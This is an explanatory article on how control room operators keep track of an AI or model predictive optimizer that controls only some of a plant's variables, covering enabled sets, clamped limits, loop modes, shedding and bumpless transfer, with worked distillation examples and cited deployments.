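# How operators keep track of an AI optimizer that controls only some of a plant's variables

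## Who controls what in a plant with an AI optimizer

An AI optimizer in a refinery, gas plant or chemical works is a program that continually adjusts the process, usually to hold product quality while using less energy or making more product. It works above the plant's basic controls, and the control room operators supervise it. Its designers give it a list of valves and setpoints to move, and the operators can let it move all, some or none of them at any time. When they allow only some, the optimizer has partial control, and the operators have to keep track of which variables it can move.

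### From the valve to the operator

A good example is a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, and a condenser at the top turns the rising vapour back into liquid. Some of that liquid leaves as the overhead product. The rest, called reflux, runs back down the column and washes heavier components out of the vapour. More steam sends more material to the top, including impurities. More reflux makes the overhead product purer but leaves less of it to sell.

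The valves, one on the steam line and one on the reflux line, are at the bottom of the control hierarchy. The distributed control system (DCS), the plant's basic control computers, is above them and runs a separate loop for each flow. The steam loop measures the steam flow, compares it with a setpoint (its target value) and opens or closes the valve to remove the difference. Most of these loops use PID control, a formula based on the size of the difference, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

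Each loop has its own switch. In manual, the operator sets the valve opening directly. In automatic, the operator enters a setpoint and the loop adjusts the valve. In cascade, another program writes the setpoint, which is how an optimizer normally acts on the column. The steam loop responds only to steam flow, whereas the optimizer coordinates steam with reflux because both affect purity. The operator sets the limits the optimizer must respect, chooses which variables it may move, and takes over when necessary. Alarms and interlocks (automatic trips) act regardless of who or what is in control.

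Control engineers sort the quantities in such a unit by role, using standard names found in the textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* (Seborg et al., 2011). Manipulated variables (MVs) are the inputs the control system can set directly, here the setpoints for steam and reflux. Controlled variables (CVs) are the outputs it has to keep at a target or within limits, such as the impurity in the overhead product. Disturbance variables, also called feedforward variables, are influences the controller can measure but not change, such as the feed rate when the unit upstream determines it.

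### How model predictive control works

The established kind of optimizer is model predictive control (MPC). It uses an explicit model of the process to predict how the process will respond, and repeatedly computes the best moves within limits. Shell Oil and the French firm ADERSA developed MPC independently in the 1970s. Seborg and colleagues cite a survey that counted over 4,500 applications by the end of 1999, most of them in refineries and petrochemical plants.

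Each cycle starts with a forecast. The controller stores a curve for every pair of input and output, showing how the output responds over time to a step in the input. In one worked example from the chapter, the input rises by one unit and the output does not move at all for three minutes. It has risen by 0.32 at the fourth minute, by 2.75 at the fifteenth and by 4.97 at the eightieth, on its way to 5. In a linear model such responses simply add up, so the forecast for an output y, made at time k for j steps ahead, is

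ŷ(k+j) = S₁Δu(k+j−1) + S₂Δu(k+j−2) + … + SⱼΔu(k) + ŷ°(k+j)

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are points on the response curve, each Δu is a present or future move of the input, and ŷ° is where the output would go without those moves. The last term includes the delayed effects of all past moves. The controller also compares the latest measurement with its forecast for that moment and shifts the whole forecast by the difference. This is how it usually compensates for disturbances it cannot measure and errors in its model.

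Next the controller works out where the column ought to settle. For this it needs only the end point of each curve, the steady-state gain. Elnawawi (2020), in *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control*, defines the gain as the change in one CV per unit change in one MV while all other MVs stay put, and gives a sample matrix of four gains. With distillation variables attached to Elnawawi's numbers, purely for illustration, it looks like this:

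| | Steam setpoint up by 1 | Reflux setpoint up by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead impurity | +2 | −1 |
| Reflux valve opening | 0 | +3 |

Each column shows the effects of one MV. An extra unit of steam raises the impurity by 2 and does not move the reflux valve, while an extra unit of reflux lowers the impurity by 1 and opens the valve by 3 percentage points. Each row shows everything that moves one CV. Rows and columns are easy to confuse. Elnawawi notes that DMCPlus, a widely used MPC package, prints its matrices with the MVs as rows, and in the same work, the commentary on the sample matrix has the −1 and the 0 swapped because it follows the rows instead of the columns.

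The controller combines the gains with prices in a linear program, which finds the most profitable point within a set of limits. Suppose the impurity is 4 units below its limit and the reflux valve can open 12 points further. Suppose also that each extra unit of steam earns 3 in recovered product, after paying for the steam, and each extra unit of reflux costs 1. If s and r are the changes in steam and reflux, the controller maximizes 3s − r while keeping 2s − r ≤ 4 and 3r ≤ 12. The solution is to raise both by 4, which adds 8 in profit and brings the impurity and the valve to their limits.

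Someone watching the screens would see the optimizer raise the reflux, which loses money on its own and is profitable only because it allows more steam. With the reflux fixed, steam could rise by only 2 and the profit would be 6, a small example of how disabling one variable changes what an optimizer does with the others. It is also normal for the optimizer to settle at two limits, since a linear program has its optimum at a corner where limits meet. An operator who prefers some margin may well find this uncomfortable.

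The dynamic part of the controller computes a sequence of moves that brings the forecast to the new targets. Elnawawi explains that the raw solution tends to be far too aggressive, so engineers add a setting called move suppression, which reduces the size of each move. The controller carries out only the first move, then waits for new measurements and calculates everything again. If the feed or a limit changes, the controller can replace any plan it displays at the next cycle.

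Seborg and colleagues list controlling as many variables as possible when a sensor or actuator is out of service among the general aims of MPC. Designers therefore plan for an MPC to run with some of its equipment missing, but this doesn't ensure that operators can follow what it is doing, which is harder when the controller is large. The MPC on the fluid catalytic cracker at the Parkland refinery in Burnaby, Canada, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, has 44 independent variables and 64 CVs. The controller cannot move all 44, because some are feedforward variables. A full matrix of independent variables against CVs has 2,816 cells.

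Elnawawi shows a legible portion with 7 MVs and 28 CVs, with values rescaled for confidentiality. Even in this portion, one MV affects 20 of the 28 CVs. The interactions are also too complicated for operators to work out in their heads during a shift. In one example, the controller compensates for a one-unit change in that MV by moving a much weaker MV by about 60 units, which then disturbs another CV.

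### What a learned optimizer changes

A learned optimizer does the same job with a process model or decision rule produced by training. Tan (2026), in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control*, describes the version sold by Imubit, Tan's employer. Its two main parts are a process model and an agent. The model is trained on years of plant history and forecasts from the last one to two hours of data. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning. It tries actions in a simulation built on the model and receives a score for profit and for staying within constraints, and over many trials the training adjusts it towards higher scores. The finished agent is a policy, a function that turns current readings into moves, and it issues new setpoints in the plant every few minutes.

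Tan argues for the change because linear models assume proportional responses, and many units do not respond proportionally. Catalysts age, furnaces foul, and a cracker's yield varies nonlinearly with temperature and additive dose. This is a vendor's argument, but the physical point is sound, and MPC engineers accepted it long ago. Seborg and colleagues mention neural networks among the models used in nonlinear MPC, so the two families overlap.

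Operators can look up less about a trained model or policy than about linear MPC. In the small matrix above, the effect of reflux on impurity is always −1, and an engineer can print it on a card. In a trained model, that effect depends on the state of everything else. An engineer can estimate it by changing the reflux slightly in simulation, but the estimate holds only near that operating point. A trained policy is even harder to inspect, because training has already fixed the trade-off between steam and purity, and there may be no linear program whose limits and prices would explain a particular move. The contrast shouldn't be overstated, since few people could read 2,816 gains anyway. But a specialist who is asked why the reflux went up can find the answer in the numbers with linear MPC, and may have to reconstruct it with a learned policy.

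The word "learned" can also mislead readers about whether an optimizer keeps learning after installation. Tan describes the technology as continuously learning. Other suppliers train a policy on a simulator, install it, and later replace it with a new version, so its behaviour changes on the day of the update.

### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

One of the better-described cases is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan, which purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 conference report produced with support from the vendor, Yokogawa, describes how the plant handed the valves over to a reinforcement learning policy. Engineers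 trained the policy on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. After that, the policy moved the valves directly, within rule-based limits and with the ordinary alarms and interlocks still active.

The policy ran for 35 days in January and February 2022 without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after almost a year of field testing, and by 2026 it had been in service for more than four years. ENEOS's own figure for the steam saving is about 40% compared with operators adjusting the valves by hand. This comparison doesn't show how the policy would perform against a well-tuned MPC, though the plant's staff say they had tried and failed to automate those valves with conventional advanced control.

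Operators could switch the AI off, but during the 35-day run they phoned one of the interviewees in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* several times to ask whether it was all right to stop it. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. According to the same interview, they have since become comfortable with it.

The larger case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* describes several coordinated agents that control acid gas removal, the step that washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of raw gas with an amine solution. Steam then boils those gases out of the amine, in a column much like the one above, so the plant can reuse the solution. The agents use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as at Yokkaichi, Factorial Kernel Dynamic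 Policy Programming, which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them and connected them to the plant's existing DCS. It introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. In the earlier phases, operators and ordinary loops presumably still ran the sections that the agents had not reached.

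In their own initial results, Aramco and Yokogawa report 10–15% less amine and steam use, around 5% less electricity use, a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions. The announcement does not give a baseline, list the variables the agents control, or state how often operators take variables back. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* dates the news to 29 October 2025, when the companies said a detailed evaluation was under way. Its later article, *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, repeats both the figures and that description. By early December 2026 neither company appears to have published the evaluation's outcome. Fadhili is therefore good evidence that a major operator will give learned agents direct control of a core gas-treating process, but rather weak evidence about how well that works.

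Other announced projects are at an earlier stage. In January 2026 the petrochemical company Borouge completed a proof of concept with Honeywell in live production at Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports potential gains of up to 20%, which the companies inferred from the trial.

The release of version R7.02 of Yokogawa's CENTUM control system may matter more for the control room. It went on sale on 19 November 2026 with AI functions as standard, as Yokogawa announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary that no human checked before publication, the learned controller runs as a block inside the same hardware as the ordinary loops, and operators follow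 it from their usual station as they would a PID loop. If so, operators will find it easily on the screen, but they may wrongly expect it to respond to a single measurement, as a PID loop does, when it may respond to many.

### Sharing control, and losing track of it

An operator can divide control of a distillation column with the optimizer one variable at a time. The enabled set is the list of manipulated variables (MVs) that the optimizer may move at a given moment. If the operator disables the reflux and leaves the steam enabled, the optimizer keeps writing the steam setpoint and the operator becomes responsible for the reflux.

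Clamping a variable has nearly the same effect as disabling it, but is harder to notice. The operator leaves the reflux enabled but narrows its limits to, say, 20.0 and 20.2 tonnes an hour. The optimizer can now hardly move the reflux, but the screen still lists it as enabled. A colleague starting a shift who glances at the status column will believe that the optimizer has two variables to work with.

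The operator can also switch the whole optimizer out, leaving people and DCS loops to run the column, and switch it back in later. The Yokkaichi staff say that if something goes wrong, they stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation.

Each of these arrangements puts the automation in a different mode, meaning that it responds differently to the same situation. Suppose the impurity starts to climb. If both variables are enabled, the optimizer can cut steam, add reflux or do both. If the reflux is clamped, it can do little except adjust the steam. If the optimizer is switched out, the operator has to correct the impurity.

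Mode awareness means knowing which mode the automation is in and what it will do in that mode. An operator may know that the reflux is disabled but not foresee what the optimizer will now do with the steam. A mode error is an action, or a failure to act, that suits the mode the operator believes is active but not the actual mode. For example, an operator might wait for the optimizer to bring the impurity down when someone switched the optimizer out an hour ago. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected.

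All of these involve the operator's mental model, which is what the operator believes about how a system behaves and what state it is in. Analysts who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that treats both people and machines as controllers, call it the operator's process model. It can be wrong about the mode, as in the case of the clamped reflux, or right about the mode but too narrow to cover the system's behaviour. The operators who phoned at Yokkaichi knew that the AI was on and which two valves it controlled. But the AI could work both valves at the same time, which their colleagues said a person cannot do.

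## How switching off one variable changes what the optimizer does with the others

Disabling one variable usually changes what an optimizer does with all the others. The optimizer looks for the best combination of moves, so when a variable drops out, it has to find a different combination. A valve that was opening may start to close, even though the prices, the limits and the state of the plant have not changed.

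### A worked example with feed and steam

Suppose a plant sells the liquid that leaves the bottom of a column. Steam boils a light impurity out of this liquid, so more steam makes the product purer. (Steam had the opposite effect in the column described earlier, which sold its overhead product.) More feed gives the plant more to sell but also brings in more impurity.

Let F and S be the changes in feed and steam from their present values. A unit of feed earns 3 and a unit of steam costs 1, so profit changes by 3F − S. The impurity changes by F − S and can rise by 2 before it reaches its limit. Feed and steam can each move up or down by at most 5.

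With both variables enabled, the optimizer raises the feed by 5, the most it can. This alone would raise the impurity by 5, so the optimizer adds 3 units of steam to limit the rise to 2. The profit is 15 − 3 = 12.

If the operator disables the feed, the optimizer can change only the steam. Steam costs money and the product is purer than it needs to be, so the optimizer cuts the steam by 2, which raises the impurity to its limit and saves 2. If the operator disables the steam instead, the optimizer can raise the feed by only 2, for a profit of 6.

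| Enabled set | Feed | Steam | Impurity | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed and steam | +5 | +3 | +2 | 12 |
| Steam only | 0 | −2 | +2 | 2 |
| Feed only | +2 | 0 | +2 | 6 |

The steam valve opens in one mode and closes in another, but the impurity ends at its limit in all three modes. An operator who watches only the impurity therefore can't tell the modes apart.

How much profit an operator loses by being cautious also depends on the mode. Elnawawi describes the shadow price of a limit, which is the change in the best achievable profit when the limit moves by one unit. The impurity limit has a shadow price of 1 while the steam is enabled, because one more unit of permitted impurity saves one unit of steam. With only the feed enabled, the shadow price is 3, because the extra unit allows one more unit of feed. An operator who keeps the product slightly purer than the specification therefore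 gives up three times as much profit in that mode.

An optimizer that controls fewer variables is also less able to correct for disturbances. If the feed becomes dirtier and adds 8 to the impurity, an optimizer that controls both variables can bring the impurity back to its limit by raising the steam by 5 and cutting the feed by 1. If it controls only the steam, the impurity stays at least 1 unit over the limit.

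### How MPC recalculates with the variables it has left

MPC can find the right answer in each of these modes because it solves the problem again every time it runs, typically every 30 seconds to 2 minutes. Qin and Badgwell's (2003) survey of commercial MPC products describes how the controller reads each MV's value and the status of the loop or valve beneath it. If the loop is unavailable, the controller drops the MV from the list of variables it can move and treats it as a measured disturbance. If the loop's valve is already fully open or closed, the controller may move the MV in one direction only. It then calculates a new target and new moves for the remaining MVs.

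Because a disabled variable becomes a measured disturbance, the optimizer still responds to it. With only the steam enabled, the best steam move is S = F − 2, where F is the feed move the operator makes by hand. If the operator raises the feed by 4, the optimizer changes the steam move from −2 to +2. An operator who takes over the feed can therefore still cause the optimizer to move the steam valve.

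The number of variables left also matters. When a controller has more manipulated variables (MVs) than controlled variables (CVs), many combinations of MV values give the same result. *Setting Targets for Manipulated Variables*, a MathWorks software guide, describes how to set a target for one MV in this case and let the others take whatever values the outputs require. Disabling a few MVs may then do little harm. But if enough MVs drop out, CVs outnumber MVs and the controller can't meet every target. According to Qin and Badgwell, the DMC-plus package ranks its CVs and never sacrifices a higher one to improve a lower one. An operator who disables an MV may therefore see a low-ranked CV drift from its target even though the controller is working correctly.

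*Model Predictive Control in Industry*, a paper by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues for the 2015 ADCHEM conference on control of chemical processes, warns that dropping manipulated or controlled variables from a large model predictive controller makes unexpected moves relatively likely, because the controller re-optimizes with the variables that remain. These moves may be correct or may be unwanted side effects of an unusual operating mode, and operators may question even the correct ones. The paper gives no count of how often this happens, but Forbes, Patwardhan and their colleagues work at Honeywell, Saudi Aramco and the University of British Columbia, so the warning carries some weight as a judgement from people who build and run these controllers.

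Forbes and colleagues give an example from a paper machine with two inputs and two outputs. Steam pressures in two dryer sections control the moisture of the paper at two points. After a disturbance, the second steam pressure reaches its upper limit and can no longer bring the second moisture reading down to target. Two separate loops would hold the first reading on target and leave the second too high. The MPC instead dries the paper past its target at the first point, which brings the second reading closer to target. To someone used to single loops, the controller seems to have overreacted at the first point. Forbes and colleagues say some operators will see the reason at once but many will not.

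They suggest considering several small MPCs instead of one large one. If a variable drops out of a small controller, operators can more easily anticipate what the controller will do next, and they have fewer MVs to watch. However, a single controller can account for interactions across the whole process, and in the feed-and-steam example most of the profit comes from the interaction.

### Clamping creates modes that no switch displays

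An operator can produce the same changes with both variables enabled by lowering the upper limit on the feed's move from 5 to a smaller number h. For any h from 0 to 5, the optimizer raises the feed to the limit (F = h) and sets the steam so that the impurity rises by exactly 2 (S = h − 2). The profit is 3h − (h − 2) = 2h + 2.

| Upper limit on feed (h) | Feed | Steam | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
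| 5 | +5 | +3 | 12 |
| 3 | +3 | +1 | 8 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The optimizer adds steam to clean up the extra feed when the limit h is above 2, but saves steam when h is below 2 because the feed then brings in so little impurity. At h = 0, its moves are identical to those in the steam-only mode. The screen still lists both variables as enabled in every row, so clamping creates modes that the switches don't show. The limits are usually on a screen somewhere, but an operator has to know the normal limits to notice an unusual one.

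Clamping is common. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, in *MPC*, call it pinching and say operators typically do it when a controller performs badly or when they don't understand it, which keeps the process in a region where they feel comfortable. Operators and engineers also clamp variables for ordinary reasons, such as a faulty instrument or a temporary condition in the plant. Elnawawi reports that conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may have forgotten the clamp. Engineers at the Parkland refinery said MPC users often have to trace problems with wrongly clamped limits in their daily work. Each clamp takes one degree of freedom from the controller, which then pursues its targets in less desirable ways, such as changing the feed rate.

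The clamp may be several steps away from the symptom. In a small worked example of Elnawawi's, with three MVs and four CVs, one CV drops from the upper limit where it normally sits. The only MV that affects it has moved down, but nobody has clamped that MV. Tracing the cause leads through a second CV, a second MV and a third CV to the third MV, which can't move down any further because its lower limit is clamped. Someone who follows this method without knowing the process has to check all seven variables. In Parkland's cracker controller, a single variable may have 30 or so links to others, so there are far more paths to check at every step.

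### How many modes there are

If operators can switch each of n variables on or off independently, there are 2ⁿ possible enabled sets, so two variables give 4 and eight give 256. Of those 256 sets, 254 are forms of partial control, since the other two enable either every variable or none.

Clamping raises the total to 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations if each of the eight variables can be free, clamped or disabled. This count treats a clamp as all or nothing, but the behaviour in the feed example changes partway through the range of h. Operators can also drop CVs, which adds more combinations.

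These totals overstate the practical problem, since operators will never use most of the combinations and many of them produce similar behaviour. A computer could easily solve all 256 steady-state problems for a linear controller with eight MVs at today's prices and limits. But the results would change with the prices and limits, and no operator could memorize them. Real controllers can also be much larger. The largest application in Qin and Badgwell's survey had 603 by 283 variables, and they call it "nearly impossible" to check every subset of a process that a controller may meet in future operation.

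A controller that behaves well with all its variables may behave badly with an untested subset of them. Darby and colleagues explain that this tends to happen when the strong MVs are unavailable and the controller has to use weaker ones. If the steam in the example had only a tenth of its effect on impurity, the optimizer would need 30 units instead of 3 to clean up the same feed. With several variables and slightly wrong gains, such large moves can make the plant cycle or become unstable.

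Losing a measurement can have a similar effect. Qin and Badgwell describe a simulated catalytic cracker in which an oxygen analyser fails, leaving the controller with two temperatures to control. The two respond to the inputs in nearly the same way, so controlling them independently would take very large moves. A built-in check detects this and drops one temperature from the control problem. With the check turned off, the controller makes erratic moves.

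Commissioning can't cover every case either. Darby and colleagues estimate that it takes two to three weeks, and some combinations of limits appear only at certain times of year. They advise companies to keep someone on site who can explain the controller's moves when operators ask.

### A learned policy with a blocked output

Unlike MPC, a trained policy doesn't solve the problem again when a variable drops out. Suppose engineers trained one on the feed-and-steam column with both variables always available. In the current state it outputs F = +5 and S = +3, which is correct as long as the DCS carries out both moves.

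If the operator disables the feed and the policy has no input that reflects this, it outputs the same two moves, but the DCS writes only the steam move. The plant pays for 3 more units of steam without the extra feed they were meant to clean up, so the profit is −3. Cutting the steam would have earned 2. If the operator disables the steam instead, the DCS writes only the feed move of +5. The impurity rises by 5 and exceeds its limit by 3. The profit formula still gives 15, the highest figure in the example, because it omits the cost of product that fails its specification.

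A clamp causes a milder version of the same error. When the DCS clamps the feed move to +1, it still writes the full steam move of +3, and the profit is 0. MPC would have cut the steam by 1, for a profit of 4.

This example covers a single step, but a real policy reads the plant again a few minutes later. Whether this feedback helps depends on what the policy has learned. If the policy always moves toward the best point for both variables together, its next output after the first blocked feed move will be 5 more units of feed and no change in steam. The DCS will block the feed again, and the steam will stay 3 units too high as long as the feed is disabled. But a policy that has learned to respond to high impurity partly by cutting feed would bring the impurity down even when it can't move the steam.

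The example also leaves out constraint filters, which check a policy's moves before the DCS writes them. With the steam disabled, a filter that predicts the impurity would prevent off-specification product by reducing the feed move from +5 to +2, which is also the best possible move in that mode. With the feed disabled, the same filter would still allow the wasteful steam move of +3, because extra steam breaks no limit.

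MPC makes similar mistakes when it lacks the right information. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) compared an MPC with a reinforcement learning policy in push tests on a flying robot. A simulated fault changed the strength of all four thrusters, reducing the thrust of three by 10–20%. The MPC had no information about the fault, and the policy had not trained on it. The policy recovered from considerable pushes, while the MPC failed in almost all the tests. The researchers expected an MPC with an estimate of the failure to do much better. In a plant, MPC normally receives the status of each variable from the DCS. Much of its advantage in partial control comes from that signal, which a learned policy could also receive.

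### Preparing a policy for missing variables

*Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (2018) describes decision problems in which any subset of the actions may be available at each step. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (2019) explains one solution, which is to rank the actions in every state and take the highest-ranked one that is available. For the column, each action would be a pair of moves. The pair +5 and +3 ranks first, and with the feed blocked, the best remaining pair is 0 and −2. This method doesn't work with a policy that outputs only its first choice, because such a policy doesn't provide a ranking of the other pairs.

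Most of the 2025 and 2026 experiments concern actuator failures in robots and aircraft, whereas plant operators disable actuators on purpose. The control problem is much the same, but the success rates don't apply to refineries.

The simplest remedy is to give the policy one extra input per variable, with 1 for enabled and 0 for disabled. It can then learn to raise the steam when both the feed and the steam are enabled, and to cut it when the feed is disabled. These inputs wouldn't show whether a variable is clamped, so the policy would also need the current limits.

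Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea on a simulated small aircraft whose ailerons or rudder could jam. The controller received six numbers that specified which surfaces had jammed and at what angle. A jammed surface closely resembles a disabled MV because both stay at a fixed value. Marquis and Farhood decided against training a separate controller for every failure and switching between them, because that creates too many modes.

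A single network can be difficult to train because different failures require different responses, and training on one can undo what the network learned from another. In the column, training with both variables pushes the steam output towards +3, while training with steam alone pushes it towards −2. Marquis and Farhood therefore compared adding the six numbers to the policy's other inputs with feeding them to a second network, called a hypernetwork, which adjusted the policy network's parameters. The hypernetwork versions coped better with failures that changed over time in ways absent from training.

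A policy needs practice with variables switched off. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) describes a simulated floating robot that had to reach a point and stay there while up to four of its eight thrusters malfunctioned. With four thrusters failing, a policy trained without failures succeeded in 4.8% of attempts. A policy trained with failures, but without a signal showing which thrusters had failed, succeeded in 70.2%. One that received this signal succeeded in 82.4%.

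The signal mattered most when thrusters stopped responding, which is the failure most like a blocked output. With four dead thrusters, the success rate was 52.2% without the signal and 80.1% with it. When mixed failures began partway through an attempt, much as an operator might disable a variable during a shift, the success rate was 64.7% without the signal and 75.5% with it.

Practising with failures may not have been enough by itself. During training, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez also gave the true state of the thrusters to the critic, a second network that estimates how well the policy is doing and is not used after training. Policies with a memory but without this help reached only 4.0% at best. The paper defines its 4.8% baseline as trained without failures but elsewhere describes it as if it had practised with them. If the second description is right, the improvement came from the critic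 and not from the practice. In either case, a plant can fairly simply give its optimizer the status of every variable, both in training and in use, because the DCS already holds it.

Training can sample combinations at random instead of going through them one by one. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) did this with a controller for the DIII-D fusion experiment. At the start of each training run, each of 114 sensor channels had a 30% chance of being blank. The resulting policy worked with arbitrary subsets of sensors and performed nearly as well as one trained for a single fixed subset. Missing sensors are easier to handle than missing actuators because the controller loses information but can still act. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) also points out that the best policy for all the actions together may not be the best for a particular subset.

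Some policies work out from recent behaviour which actuators have failed. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) uses a separate network to estimate how well each joint of a robot responds, so that the policy can redistribute its effort. A similar method could help a plant optimizer detect a sticking valve whose loop still shows as healthy. It would be a roundabout way to detect that a variable has been switched off, since the DCS can report that directly.

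Other researchers leave the original policy unchanged and train a second one to correct it, which might suit a plant where the original is already approved. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026) does this for a robot hand with 16 joints. The training faults include commands that never reach a joint, which is almost exactly what happens when the DCS blocks a write. *CAPABLE* (2026) also adds corrections to a fixed policy, for a robot arm, and tests them on failures of joints that never failed in training. It limits each correction to a tenth of an action's maximum size, which would be 0.5 on the column's scale, far too little to change a steam move from +3 to −2 in one step.

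*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) presents a method that restricts a policy to a permitted set of actions, which depends on the current state. The restriction guarantees safety if engineers have verified that every action in the set is safe. The method can handle limits that involve several variables, such as F − S ≤ 2 in the column. With the steam disabled, the permitted set would shrink to feed moves of +2 or less.

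A filter of this kind can block or reduce a bad move, but it would not add a move on a different variable, which is sometimes needed when one variable is missing. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a reactor that produces heat. Normally a cooling valve holds the temperature. If something keeps the valve nearly closed, cooling can no longer hold the temperature, and the controller has to reduce the flow into the reactor.

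*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language models as supervisors of a simulated reactor and distillation column in 20 fault scenarios. Fixed checks on the proposed actions improved the results of a small model with 3 billion parameters. But in four scenarios in which the column lost its condenser, the paper's analysis found no single permitted action that would recover the process.

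## What happens when the optimizer is switched out and back in

The optimizer and the DCS loops beneath it have separate modes, so an operator has to check both to know what controls the steam. The optimizer may show as automatic while none of its moves reach the plant, or a loop may disconnect from the optimizer without anyone switching it.

### The modes of a single loop

Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), a manual for field instruments that can run control loops themselves, lists eight modes for a PID loop, including the familiar manual, automatic and cascade.

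| Mode | Source of the setpoint | Source of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Not used | Operator |
| Automatic | Operator | PID calculation |
| Cascade | Another control block | PID calculation |
| Remote cascade | Host computer | PID calculation |
| Remote output | Not used | Host computer |
| Local override | Not used | Tracking signal |
| Initialization manual | Not used | Feedback from the next block downstream |
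| Out of service | None | None, because the loop does not run |

An optimizer on a separate computer would normally write to loops in remote cascade, a mode in which the loop takes its setpoint from a remote source. A loop enters local override or initialization manual when conditions elsewhere require it, and operators don't choose these modes. Suppose a temperature loop writes the setpoint of a steam loop. If the operator switches the steam loop from cascade to automatic, the temperature loop no longer has a complete path to the valve and goes into initialization manual.

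The labels also differ between vendors. In Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)*, a loop in manual can take its output from the operator, a program, an override or an external source, so a person may not have chosen the valve opening. Rockwell also uses CV for "control variable", the loop's output, rather than for "controlled variable". *800xA for MOD 300 Operation*, an ABB manual, shows separate controls for auto/manual, remote/local and computer/local, so an operator may have to check three settings to find a setpoint's source.

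### The mode requested and the mode in force

A loop can't always enter the mode an operator selects, so many control systems store two values. *Mode Structure* (Blevins, 2012) defines the target mode as the one the operator requested and the actual mode as the one the loop may achieve under present conditions.

The actual mode should follow the target mode after a short delay, according to Rosemount's manual for its 848L instrument (2004). If it doesn't, something is preventing the change. NI's *Foundation Fieldbus Operational Modes* advises checking that the device has received its configuration and then reading the block's error field. One NI device also keeps a record of the last event after the fault has cleared, so anyone who doesn't check the time stamp could mistake an old fault for a current one.

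Some requests never take effect. If engineers have enabled the Confirm button on the ABB panel, the operator has to click it within a set time after entering a change. Otherwise the old value stays and the button returns to its normal colour. An operator who is answering an alarm when the time runs out could easily believe the change went through.

### Changes that nobody commanded

A loop in remote cascade needs regular setpoints from the host computer. If no valid setpoint arrives within a fixed time limit, the loop "sheds", meaning it drops to a simpler mode. Rosemount's loops shed from remote cascade to automatic and from remote output to manual. A loop can shed even when the optimizer is working properly, if an engineer has set the time limit too short.

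Operators can easily miss a loop shedding to automatic because the loop keeps working. The steam loop should hold its last setpoint, so the steam flow stays steady and its trend looks normal. But nothing adjusts the steam when the impurity changes. The operator has to notice this and correct the impurity by hand, perhaps after months without practice.

When the flow reading itself goes bad, however, the loop reverts to manual and the valve stops responding to flow. Engineers can choose whether the target mode changes to manual as well, so two loops on the same column that look identical could behave differently after the same fault. If the target is left at automatic, the loop should return to automatic by itself once the reading recovers. Otherwise, it stays in manual until someone switches it back.

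Interlocks can also change what a loop does. Rockwell Automation describes loops whose setpoint and output both shed when an interlock acts, with an option to hold the last good output.

How much of the optimizer drops out depends on how engineers have connected it. The MPC products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed drop an unavailable MV and continue with the others. Siemens' *Configuration of the MPC10x10 for Tennessee Eastman Benchmark Process* (2014) describes a stricter setup for a simulated chemical plant whose MPC has six MVs and five CVs. Siemens tells engineers to connect the controller so that a break in any of the six cascades, or a bad value for any CV, puts it into tracking. In tracking, its outputs copy the loops' setpoints instead of changing them, so a single fault or mode change can stop all the optimizer's moves.

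With the Siemens connections, an operator who takes one feed loop out of cascade also stops the optimizer from adjusting the other five setpoints. In a plant that drops variables one at a time, the optimizer would keep adjusting the others, possibly in a different direction. An operator who moves between two such units could wrongly expect one to respond like the other.

After the optimizer is switched out, for whatever reason, the process continues to respond to its last moves. In the textbook response described earlier, 45% of a move's effect is still to come after 15 minutes. An operator who sees the impurity still changing may wrongly conclude that the optimizer is still active, or add a correction that the process doesn't need.

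### How a controller resumes without a jump

While the optimizer is out, the operator may move the valves far from where it left them. Bringing a controller back without a sudden jump in its output is called bumpless transfer. Suppose the optimizer last set the steam to 20 tonnes an hour and the operator has since cut it to 16. On its return, the optimizer calculates an increase of 0.5. If it adds this to its own last value, it writes 20.5 and the steam jumps by 4.5. If it has tracked the actual setpoint, it adds the 0.5 to 16 and writes 16.5.

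Tracking therefore needs a signal from the loop back to the optimizer. Rosemount's loops send the host computer their working setpoint after applying any ramps and limits, so the host can start its calculation from the value the loop is actually using.

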